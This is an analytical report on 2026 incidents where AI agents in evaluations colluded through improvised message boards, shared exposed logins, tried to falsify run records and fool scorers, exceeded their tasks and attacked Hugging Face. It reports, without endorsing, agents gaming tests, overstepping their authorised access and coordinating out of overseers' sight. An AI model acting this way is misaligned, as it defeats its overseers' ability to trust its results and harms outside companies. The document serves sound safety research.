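The contact between agents began in a different Mythos 5 run, when one agent made public offers to collaborate that later agents took up. AISI covers this in two sentences of its public summary. It also published a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to the legal news service Out-Law. Press accounts of that report add some detail.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent deliberately put its GitHub login in a public place where other agents taking the same test could find it, and later left them written instructions. Chaos Labs reports that agents in separate runs found the login, took control of the account and began using a shared folder of code as a message board. SC Media lists the message board and the shared accounts among the unsanctioned actions.

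iTnews's version fits AISI's summary better than Chaos Labs's does, because an agent that offers to collaborate and explains how to use its accounts is clearly acting deliberately. Chaos Labs writes only that the agent "exposed" the login, which could describe an accident. An accidental exposure would resemble an agent finding files left by an earlier run.

This is also the case that Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators at OpenAI, had in mind when they wrote in a footnote that improvised message boards have appeared "in other incidents involving other companies' agents". They link to AISI's summary, which doesn't use the term "message board". Their description is still right in substance, and most of the agents were running on another company's model. The link leads to only one incident, though, not several.

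The clearest evidence of influence comes from the Sol run. Chaos Labs reports that a Sol agent recovered the login that Mythos 5 had left, used the account, and then opened a route from the outside world to its own test machine. Sol must have got the login from what the other agent left, because two agents can't separately invent the same working login, even if they can arrive at the same idea. Shared training is also a poor explanation for why they used the same account, since the two models come from different companies.

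AISI found unsanctioned actions in only one of the 35 Sol runs, so that must be the run in which Sol used the Mythos 5 account. Sol might have taken no unsanctioned actions if it hadn't found the login. The other 34 runs, which had none, are weak evidence for this. But one run is very little to go on, and the comparison would be more informative if AISI had reported how many of the 34 agents had also seen the login.

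AISI is less clear about whether the agents replied to one another. It heads this part of its summary "Collaboration between independent agents being assessed simultaneously", but then writes that "subsequent" agents found and used what the first had left. Only agents running at the same time could have replied to one another. Press accounts use the term "message board", which suggests at least some exchange, but AISI's summary contains no example of an agent giving another a job or risking its own result to help the rest. Wijk and colleagues found both in the OpenAI transcripts, where one coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

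Chaos Labs complains in its post that people treat every new disclosure as evidence of AI swarms, but its own heading for this episode is "Separate Agents Form a Swarm". If AISI counted every use of the shared account as an unsanctioned action, at most ten agents were involved.

### The reports side by side

The table compares these accounts. It includes the Opus 4.7 case as a contrast, because the models had contact but the one that read the other's work showed no apparent misconduct.

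| Report | Was the action out of scope? | Did models communicate? | Was the communication permitted? | What evidence is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes, about 1,200 agents on the main message board | No, the agents were meant to be isolated | Two long reports, with extracts from messages and reasoning, and Hugging Face's timeline |
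| AISI, simulated network | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs | Yes, through public messages and a shared account | No, although internet access was open | A summary, a technical report with extracts from reasoning, and a follow-up study of the most serious run and similar simulated cases |
| Anthropic, three break-ins | Yes by the design of the test, less clearly by the instructions | None described | Does not apply | A company post, with a promise to release one redacted transcript |
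| OpenAI, persistent internal model | Yes | None described in its misconduct | Does not apply | A company post with selected examples |
| METR, four companies | Yes, in 44 incidents | None in the kinds of incident The Decoder lists | Does not apply | A report that draws partly on non-public information |
| OpenAI, on Opus 4.7 in the speedrun | No sign of it | One way, by reading another model's entry | Apparently | A footnote and the public contest entries |

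### What the comparison can't settle

Only two of the reports about misconduct describe agents in contact with one another. Coordination looks much more common in a count of agents, because about 1,200 agents used OpenAI's main message board, compared with six runs at Anthropic and ten at AISI. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who analyse 18 incidents, define an incident as a departure from the rules by one agent or by one coordinated set of agents. By this definition, 700 agents attacking Hugging Face together can count the same as a single agent posting its work on the wrong website. The definition is reasonable for studying how safeguards fail, but it makes coordination look rarer than a count of agents would.

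The agents also had very different opportunities to coordinate. At both OpenAI and AISI, several agents were attempting similar hard tasks over the same few days, and they could all write to the same place. Anthropic's six runs involved three models, and the earliest dated from April. Those agents may never have been able to contact another agent, so their lack of cooperation is weak evidence about whether they would have cooperated given the chance.

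Coordination is also easy to miss if nobody looks for it. Anthropic searched for runs in which Claude had reached the internet and got into real systems. Its post doesn't mention a search for messages between runs, so it doesn't rule them out. AISI found the shared account only because an alert about a different run led it to review all 122. The Decoder reports that in late July METR recommended that investigators of serious incidents check whether different copies of a model had colluded. Wijk and colleagues then had that question written into the terms of their investigation at OpenAI.

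First reports of an incident can be badly incomplete. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that discusses several of the summer's incidents, says that OpenAI initially described agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. Later investigations showed that the incident had begun earlier and involved many more agents. Anthropic's July post was also a first report, written a week after the company began its review. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the same month, marks every claim about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as preliminary, which was sensible given how much the OpenAI account changed in August.

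Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record contains only departures that someone observed and chose to disclose. This makes it unsafe to treat the published cases as a sample of what agents generally do. In *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that the first two disclosures, which came within nine days, do not establish a pattern across the industry.

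The possibility of agents working together was hardly new. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 catalogue of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, which includes both collusion and unplanned coordination. They also cite a study by Motwani and colleagues of agents that hide messages inside innocent-looking content. The agents in the OpenAI and AISI cases were much less subtle. One group put its notes in folder names on a server that OpenAI ran, and the other left them on a public website.

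## Three readings of the reports

Readers of the same reports disagree about what they show. Some see an early sign of a danger that will grow as models improve. Others see a badly run test that produced strange behaviour. Still others think OpenAI has controlled too much of the evidence for any outsider to decide.

Many commentators hold parts of more than one view, and what they knew depended on when they wrote. OpenAI staff first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, so the sceptics who wrote in July were mostly judging a simpler story, in which models had escaped from a test and looked for the answers.

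### An emerging risk

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, makes the fullest case for alarm in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. She argues that capable agents with a shared problem will find one another, pool what they discover and exceed limits they know about.

Cotra starts with how much reward hacking has changed. About a year ago, she says, one agent would typically spend minutes finding and editing the tests it had to pass. The most ambitious cases in METR's survey of four companies took hours. In July the agents spent about five days on shared projects, some of which might have needed weeks to succeed. They also knew they were cheating, since they expected to fail if the scorer saw how they had got their answers.

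It also worries Cotra that the agents gathered internet access and other resources because these might be useful, often without a specific plan for them. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same general means. It worries her too that some agents risked their own results to help the rest. She argues that the joint projects would have made much less progress without these agents, because many of the experiments could ruin the score of the agent that tried them.

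Patel had earlier argued to Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, that a conspiracy among many agents should collapse as soon as one of them reports it. According to Cotra, the agents hardly ever considered telling a human, and those that did decided against it. Patel now thinks he underrated how alike the copies are. A thousand people would probably include a few who objected, but a thousand copies of one model with similar instructions might not. This is a good argument, but Patel overstates it when he says the agents got away with their conspiracy for three months, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June and didn't act on it.

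The main evidence on the other side is the investigators' own finding, summarized by Greenblatt, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra finds this comforting but fragile. The agents worked on fooling an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one, and she expects they would have worked on fooling humans if the paper had described human reviewers. She also thinks this incident may be the clearest warning anyone gets, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and broke into an outside company, which led to an investigation. Quieter agents that stayed inside an AI company might leave no evidence for the public to find.

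In her most quoted remark, Cotra wrote on Substack that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. The post, which she presents as her personal view, compares the incident with the reward hacks known six months earlier. She meant that the agents' behaviour was more than halfway from those cases to a takeover in its scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She was not estimating the probability or date of a takeover.

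She expects that within about six months agents will become able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, though she told Patel that a dramatic improvement in security could prevent this. She finds it plausible that the hidden agents would then recruit newer models and slowly gain control of the company. There is no scale for measuring the 50%, so it is best taken as a sign of how much the incident surprised a well-informed person.

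Others reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI that pursues success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. This explanation requires only training that rewards success, not loyalty between agents. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, wrote in July that if the incident didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. The blogger Zvi collected this and other reactions from AI company staff in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*.

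*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the broader claim in its title that "we are losing control of AI agents". The Hugging Face case alone can't support that, because it concerns one company's agents.

### A product of unusual conditions

OpenAI is the most important holder of the opposite view. In the alignment chapter of its technical report, it calls the incident "an outlier scenario" in which three rare things coincided: impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

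The argument is that an agent with a solvable task has less reason to explore its sandbox. If it gives up early, it may never find the message board, and if there are no messages to find, it has to work everything out alone. OpenAI adds that these agents lacked its production safeguards and that the message board put them in a situation outside their usual training.

Many security specialists saw an ordinary failure to keep an intruder out. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar, who called the attack "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Describing the outside accounts the agents had used, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that "the front door was left open". In this view, the techniques were old and any capable team of human testers could have used them.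 The agents stood out for their stamina. Nico Waisman of the security company XBOW said they were noisy because nobody had asked them to be quiet.

This convincingly explains how the agents got in, but not why they went to Hugging Face at all. The computer scientist Cal Newport's answer is that OpenAI had connected a model without its usual guardrails to powerful hacking tools for ExploitGym, and that people build such systems to get round network restrictions and break into servers. He notes that ExploitGym's makers had already found that agents often used a different flaw from the one they were given. He sees no "rogue" agent and no surprising new ability. He thinks it makes no sense to attribute malice to a language model, and he blames OpenAI for not taking enough care when it let an unpredictable system carry out its own plans.

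Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, similarly told Live Science that humans had created a test that rewarded reaching an objective, had relaxed some of the normal controls, and had underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route.

One of Newport's readers replied that a very capable system can do great harm without malice, just by pursuing a narrow goal. The reader is right, and some of Newport's own evidence supports the point. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods" to compete with Anthropic, and that its staff were unsurprised by the incident. If the training made such an incident more likely, part of the problem lies in the model, and a better sandbox wouldn't fix that part.

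Newport was also writing before the August reports, about a single system that had come up with an odd plan. ExploitGym did not involve agents asking one another for help or assigning jobs.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done it for years. In his view, the models' capability had changed, and he expects people to look back on the incident as an inflection point. If Saxe is right, Newport's explanation is weaker, because it depends on OpenAI having been unusually careless. OpenAI's own explanation is weakened less, because it depends on a rare combination of conditions, not on an unusual test. But developers want persistent models, and test makers keep setting impossible tasks by mistake, so the combination may not stay rare.

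### A record the company controls

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying". OpenAI launched the agents, kept the records, chose which week the investigators would study and afterwards shut the main model down. If outsiders can't examine the training or run the model again, they can't tell whether the July incident was a freak event or typical of what is coming.

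This argument doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to be dishonest. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI said in July that it had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Patel, in his interview with Cotra, mentions an instruction not to cheat. Because the public can't check the wording, it can't tell whether the agents ignored a clear rule, which would support Cotra's case, or took an aggressive instruction too far, which would support Newport's.

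Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, using an estimated $400,000 of credits with the company, and warned that this could weaken their findings. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Cotra, one of the people most worried by the incident, says the investigators would have struggled to notice if Sol had tried to hide the worst material, though she doesn't think it did.

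Criticism of OpenAI's control continued into November, when the company announced agreements with four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve researchers in many cases and choose which staff the researchers speak to. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* had complained more generally that all such oversight is voluntary, so companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

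In a passage reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't heavily censor their report, but it doesn't cover the questions they weren't permitted to investigate.

Some critics also suspect a publicity motive. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that the July announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, argued that describing the model as "going rogue" makes the product sound powerful and moves the blame from the company to the model. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought both companies ended up looking a little too good.

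Platformer calls the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous", because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and ended up with law enforcement involved. Later events support this. By early August, Fortune (2026) described "a PR crisis with no end in sight". In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

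So OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged the incident, but it could still have chosen how to present it. In July it had something to gain from sounding powerful. Now, with a stock market listing ahead and a lawsuit to defend, it has more reason to make the incident look like a freak event. Readers correcting for the company's bias therefore can't assume that it always exaggerates or always plays things down.

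### OpenAI's report supports both sides

In its chapter on security, OpenAI calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It warns other organisations that agents can share discoveries and build on one another's progress, and urges them to change their defences. Cotra could agree with nearly all of this. In the later chapter on alignment, however, OpenAI describes the same incident as an outlier.

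The two chapters don't contradict each other. A single case is enough to show what agents can do together, which is the security chapter's subject, but it is poor evidence of how readily models will behave this way, which the alignment chapter addresses.

Neither chapter supports its side quite as well as it first appears to. The attackers in OpenAI's security warning are mostly people who would use groups of agents on purpose, which is a different danger from agents organising themselves. OpenAI also writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", although the agents found nothing at Hugging Face that showed them how to fool the scorer. In the alignment chapter, OpenAI reports that some models had in rare cases learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit, so the behaviour predates the unusual events of July.

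### Triggers and tendencies

A trigger is a condition that sets off a behaviour on a particular occasion, while a tendency is a lasting feature of a model that makes the behaviour likely whenever a suitable trigger occurs. For example, someone with a nut allergy may go years without a reaction until they eat a meal containing nuts. The nuts explain why they reacted at that meal, and the allergy explains why nobody else at the table did.

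In the Hugging Face case, the possible triggers are the impossible tasks, the long runs and the messages from other agents. The tendency would be to look for a way around a blocked task and to treat other agents as partners. There are signs that this tendency already existed, since OpenAI confirms in a separate post that the first message board emerged during training.

Cotra accepts that the impossible tasks clearly played an important part, and thinks agents given a different kind of impossible task might never have found the message board. She also distinguishes between habits that training had directly rewarded and a general ability to make plans, since no training run could have rewarded the whole plan of attacking Hugging Face. The emerging-risk view and OpenAI's view are therefore compatible if unusual conditions triggered a tendency that was already there. Newport's view is harder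 to reconcile with either, because he sees only the ordinary unpredictability of language models.

The blogger ndurner makes a similar point from the sceptical side in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*. Ndurner writes that the models stayed corrigible this time, meaning that they accepted human correction, but that gaming a test is exactly where a less corrigible successor would hide. The models' corrigibility offers limited reassurance, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening or told the agents to stop. Ndurner also notes that professional users rely on the same persistence in their coding assistants, so developers can't simply train it away.

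The remaining dispute is about how many models have the tendency and how common the triggers are. If the tendency appears only when a flawed test is combined with very long runs and many other agents, OpenAI can fix most of the problem by repairing its tests. If a missing file is enough, ordinary work will trigger it regularly. The agent that left the note in May asking others for help was only looking for a file it couldn't reach.

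### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Cause: would the agents have behaved this way with solvable tasks, shorter runs or no messages to read? OpenAI's talk of an outlier is only reassuring if they usually would not.

2. Coordination: were the agents really working for one another, or did each use the message board to help itself? Cotra's argument leans heavily on agents that took risks for the group. The argument in Astral Codex Ten would survive without them.

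3. Persistence into ordinary use: do models carry the tendency into everyday work, and do the safeguards on customers' versions hold it back? A tendency that appears only in tests without safeguards is mainly a problem for the people who run the tests.

4. Quality of the evidence: can investigators trust the transcripts, the chains of thought and the AI models that helped them read both? Errors here could mislead the alarmed and the sceptical alike.

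5. Control of the account: how far did OpenAI's power over access and publication shape what everyone else believes about the incident? The answer could be different for the break-in, which Hugging Face recorded on its own systems, and for the training, which only OpenAI has examined.

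## Whether the test conditions caused the behaviour

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under unusual conditions. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and some had enough budget to keep trying for days. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once with access to the same package store, and none had the filters that OpenAI puts on its products. If the agents would have behaved well without these conditions, the attack was a test artefact, meaning that the test's own set-up produced it. In that case, we can learn more from it about running tests than about the models.

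One way to test whether a condition caused the behaviour is to compare agents that faced it with agents that didn't. OpenAI has published two such comparisons, one by task and one by reasoning budget. ExploitGym had earlier tested other models on the same tasks under tighter limits, which allows a third, rougher comparison.

### Agents with nowhere to go

OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

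If the 93% counts each task once, however often it came up, then an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board (0.93/0.22 divided by 0.07/0.78). Even if the agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they would have discussed only about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

If OpenAI counted mentions instead, the 47 compares amounts of talk, and a few hopeless tasks could account for much of it.

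Some gap would appear even if being stuck had no effect on how agents behave, because an agent that solves its task stops once it submits its answer and so has less time to come across the board. The factor of 47 therefore mixes the effect of being stuck with the effect of having more time, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two.

Still, an impossible task could plausibly lead an agent to the board. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent given such a task looks widely for ways to cheat. Because ExploitGym's targets are real software packages, the agent often thinks of downloading another version or looking for help online. Both ideas lead it to the package store, where it can notice the other agents.

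Being stuck on a task was not enough by itself to bring an agent to the main board, though. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 of them had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Only about 1,200 agents used the main board, so at most about 27% of the agents with unsolved tasks could have used it. Many of the others may have run out of budget before they found it.

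### Unsolved does not mean impossible

Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody could break into the target through the specified flaw. Nobody knows exactly how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible in this sense. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that some failures may come from flaws that no attacker could use, but it gives no percentage. It also says that not every task has a known solution. The estimate of roughly 30–40% comes from Wijk and colleagues, who attribute it to the test's makers.

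That estimate seems to conflict with OpenAI's count. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, about 270 to 360 should be unsolved, but only 198 remain unsolved by any model. At least 70 "impossible" tasks would then have a correct answer on record.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it. In the makers' own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the specified flaw for only 120 of them. It usually captured the other 90 through a more useful flaw nearby. A task can therefore be impossible to solve as intended and still count as solved. If OpenAI's scoring worked this way, some of its 700 solved tasks were also impossible to solve as intended, and agents hardly discussed them on the board because they had found another way to pass.

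Some of the 198 may also be merely very hard. In one *ExploitGym* experiment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had up to six hours per task. It solved 127 tasks within two hours and 204 within six, so 77 tasks only needed more time. Some of the hardest tasks are certainly solvable, because they come from a Google programme whose entries include a working attack.

An agent mid-run usually can't tell a hopeless task from a very hard one, and it may behave the same way on both. So OpenAI's figures are better evidence about stuck agents than about impossible tasks. OpenAI could remove every impossible task from ExploitGym and still have many stuck agents, because a test of a model's maximum ability has to include tasks it fails.

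### Days instead of hours

OpenAI varied its agents' reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model may reason while working on a task. Some agents had settings far higher than any customer can buy. OpenAI reports that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

This could mean that agents become less scrupulous the longer they work, and OpenAI did find that its models often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time. But longer runs would raise participation even if agents never changed. An agent with a constant 1% chance of finding the board each hour would have about a 10% chance of having found it after 10 hours, and about a 63% chance after 100 hours.

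The main board could hardly have started in a short test. PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded it, took seven hours just to get from discovering that it could create folders to using one as a message. The standard *ExploitGym* limit of two hours per task would have ended PHASEONE10841's run long before it asked anyone for help. Both July boards appeared roughly a day after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

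Long runs seem to have been necessary for an agent to start the board, but less so for others to follow. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that reached the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

A large budget also matters only if the agent uses it. In the makers' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that the flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of about 14 minutes on a task, while Mythos Preview spent about 102. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that its own models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. One model can therefore stop at an impossible task while another keeps looking for a way to complete it, and the test's designers control only part of that difference.

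### Many agents and one store

The test had 898 tasks and at least 20,000 agents, so an even spread would put about 22 agents on each task. An agent asking for help could therefore expect to find others with the same task. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with the same task finding one another on the board and forming teams to solve it or cheat on it.

Rare ideas are also more likely to appear in a test with many agents. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, a test with 20,000 agents would probably still produce one. Two agents had the idea separately within about five hours, so it was evidently not a complete fluke.

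The package store also contributed, because it did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see that others were fetching software before any of them had tried to communicate. In the *ExploitGym* paper's tests, each agent worked in its own container and could reach only a short list of approved sites. The paper doesn't describe agents contacting one another. Those agents faced the same flawed set of tasks, so impossible tasks alone do not produce a message board. But the paper's tests also used different models and much shorter runs, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

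Agents also made contact in AISI's test, which had only 122 runs, so they can try to reach each other even at a smaller scale. Scale does help to explain why about 1,200 agents gathered on one board.

### Filters switched off

The July attack probably would not have happened with the ordinary filters on, because they would have stopped the test almost as soon as it began. *ExploitGym* reports that when OpenAI's filters were turned back on for GPT-5.5, they blocked the agent before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases. In the remaining cases, the agent got no further than looking around.

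But a missing filter only removes an obstacle, so it can't explain why the July agents left their assigned targets. ExploitGym reports no attacks on outside companies, though its main tests had also run with the filters off.

A system prompt telling agents to stay within bounds is a different kind of safeguard. OpenAI reports that its production instructions and tools made the behaviour much rarer in a later experiment.

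### The check that OpenAI never ran

The agents on the board soon knew how to produce correct flags without breaking in, but they held back because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

The agents had understood *ExploitGym* correctly. In the paper, a run succeeds only if the agent captures the flag and uses the specified flaw. Two AI judges read the transcript of each apparent success, and humans settle any disagreement. On 58 runs that human experts also judged, one AI judge matched the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. But the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI scored runs the same way, when OpenAI's version of the test left out the check for the specified flaw.

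According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also instructed agents to use only the specified flaw and claimed that they would fail if they used another approach. An agent that believed both the paper and these instructions had good reason to expect a check.

The belief strongly affected the agents' behaviour. Agents that had seen a flag obtained by the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the Hugging Face attack was aimed at getting past the imagined scorer. The agents tried to swap their targets for easier ones, falsify the record of their runs or interfere with the scoring itself. These attempts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

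If the agents had known the truth, many could have submitted their flags on the first evening and stopped. There might have been no attack, and OpenAI might have recorded many false passes and overestimated what its models could do.

The agents' mistaken belief doesn't explain why they were willing to cheat. They were already looking for a way to pass without doing the task, and the belief only made cheating harder, which explains why they worked for days on such elaborate projects. A more careful test would not have removed their motive for attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had run ExploitGym exactly as its makers do, the belief would have been true and the agents would have had the same reason to attack.

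### What the conditions leave unexplained

People who doubt that the attack was a test artefact can accept most of this and reply that agents get stuck in ordinary work too. Files go missing, permissions are wrong and users ask for things that the software can't do. OpenAI says that faults in its systems make it hard to ensure that every training task has an intended solution. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular update time, but the agent's interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, took administrator control and changed the time directly, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. An office assistant could easily receive the same kind of request.

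The agents also knew they were exceeding their task. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of what agents thought they were allowed to do. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The samples are small, but they count against the idea that a badly written test simply confused the agents. However, the limit that Wijk and colleagues describe in the instructions concerns the route to the flag, which is narrower than an explicit ban on touching other companies' systems.

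Similar behaviour had appeared in May, when agents with a spreadsheet to complete or a protein file to find misused the store and left notes in it. On 13 May, one of the agents looking for the protein file also used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login in its search. None of these agents was taking ExploitGym, so the behaviour required neither a hacking test nor the mistaken belief about its scorer. But all of them were blocked, so the May cases don't show what agents do when they can finish their work normally. If anything, they strengthen the case that being stuck is the main trigger.

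### The missing comparison

The published evidence doesn't include a test of the same agents on solvable tasks, with the same budgets and the same shared store. OpenAI's 93% figure comes close, since agents with solvable tasks were running in July alongside the others. But it describes which tasks came up on the board, and the share of agents that joined, for each kind of task, would be more useful. It also can't separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of having more time.

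Wijk and colleagues could describe in detail how agents joined, but they couldn't say what set those agents apart from the rest because they had no comparable group of agents that stayed away. Almost all their transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main board, and an earlier selection came from a search for signs of the intrusion.

*ImpossibleBench*, a test framework for coding agents, takes tasks from existing coding tests and makes them impossible by changing them so that the written instructions conflict with the checks the code must pass. An agent can pass only by going against its instructions. The design is worth copying because each impossible task has an ordinary counterpart, so a researcher can see how much the impossibility itself changes an agent's behaviour.

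A version for the July case would need solvable tasks that take agents many hours, so that they don't finish and leave before finding the store's other users. The ExploitGym tasks that come with a known working attack would be a good start. Half of the agents could begin with an empty store and half with one already containing messages. All of them would run in an environment with no route to real companies.

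OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if agents with solvable tasks rarely joined the board even after running just as long. Better tests would then prevent much of this behaviour, but people who give agents ordinary work would still need to know how often the agents get stuck.

If they joined about as often as the others, impossible tasks would be a poor explanation for the behaviour. Being able to talk to other agents would be enough to cause it, and any system where many agents can write to the same place would carry some of the same risk.

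The agents might also use the board to ask for help with their own tasks without joining the cheating or the attack. That would suggest that these models communicate readily but engage in serious misconduct only when they have no other way to pass. If they used the board only when it already contained messages, preventing the first few messages would matter more than repairing the tasks.

OpenAI has deactivated the research model that made up most of the attackers, so repeating the test with that model would mean bringing it back. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also used the main board, is still available. OpenAI could also do a version of the test without new runs. It has broken down participation by reasoning effort, so it presumably knows which runs used the board. It could take the agents that were still working after, say, ten hours and compare those whose tasks other models had solved with those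 whose tasks nobody had solved. The groups would still differ in other ways, but this would remove much of the advantage that stuck agents had from running longer.

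## Whether the agents were really coordinating, and why they joined in

Blocked tasks and a shared package store help explain how agents came to meet on the main message board, but not what they did for one another there. Some of the 1,200 agents may have had the same ideas separately, and others may have picked up a tip and carried on alone. Neither would be enough for Cotra's case for alarm, which depends on agents having shared out work and taken risks for the group.

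### Ideas that agents had separately

Some of what looks organised on the board came from copies of one model thinking alike. For example, agents set up mailboxes, which were folders where they collected messages meant for them. Wijk and colleagues date the first clear one to the evening of 9 July. Its owner announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the crowded board and came up with the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of an agent copying the idea came about eight hours after that. The agents had put about 19,500 messages in mailboxes by the end of 13 July, but that total doesn't show that at least two agents had invented the mailbox.

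Similarity also helped the agents understand one another. The first message on the board was a handful of abbreviated words, which Wijk and colleagues thought other agents might find hard to follow. But agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. So similarity makes real coordination easier, as well as making independent repetition likely.

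### Messages that changed what agents did

An agent that downloads a file from the board and runs it has clearly been influenced by another agent, whereas copies of a model can all decide independently to write the same tool. Agents posted more than 5,000 files that week, and many wrote scripts to send and import them. At least three agents seem to have worked out separately how to falsify small parts of their own records, but the method that spread was one that another agent had published with instructions.

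The timing of the attack also suggests that the agents influenced one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them showed that it could read files on the company's server. The share then climbed quickly to over 90%. Their tasks hadn't changed that morning, so the news on the board is the most likely cause.

Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 agent messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, by their opening labels. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, 10% gave results and 4% were automatic logs. Only about 5% assigned work, claimed a job, or told others to wait or stop. That 5% is probably too low, because the method counted an order as information if it began as a reply, and at least one assignment the researchers quote begins as a reply.

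### Who did which job

The best evidence for a division of labour concerns an agent called PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name). It arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a full set of notes. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments over the following days.

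While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and dropped to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These are rough estimates, because Wijk and colleagues had to combine two ways of counting assignments.

Other agents took up these jobs and often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big], though they may not all have done it. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents.

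PHASEONE[big] was influential, but it didn't run the board. Other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, and PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those that divided the attackers into specialised "lanes".

The agents also made rules for sharing work. An agent could own a file or a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a team had prepared an easier replacement for a test target, and only agent B was supposed to update the shared copy. The copy disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D checked how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, got no objection and restored the copy. When B came back, it thanked D and agreed not to make changes of its own. This is hard to explain as separate agents having the same idea, because D adjusted its behaviour to the rule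 about who could update the copy, the earlier wait and B's absence.

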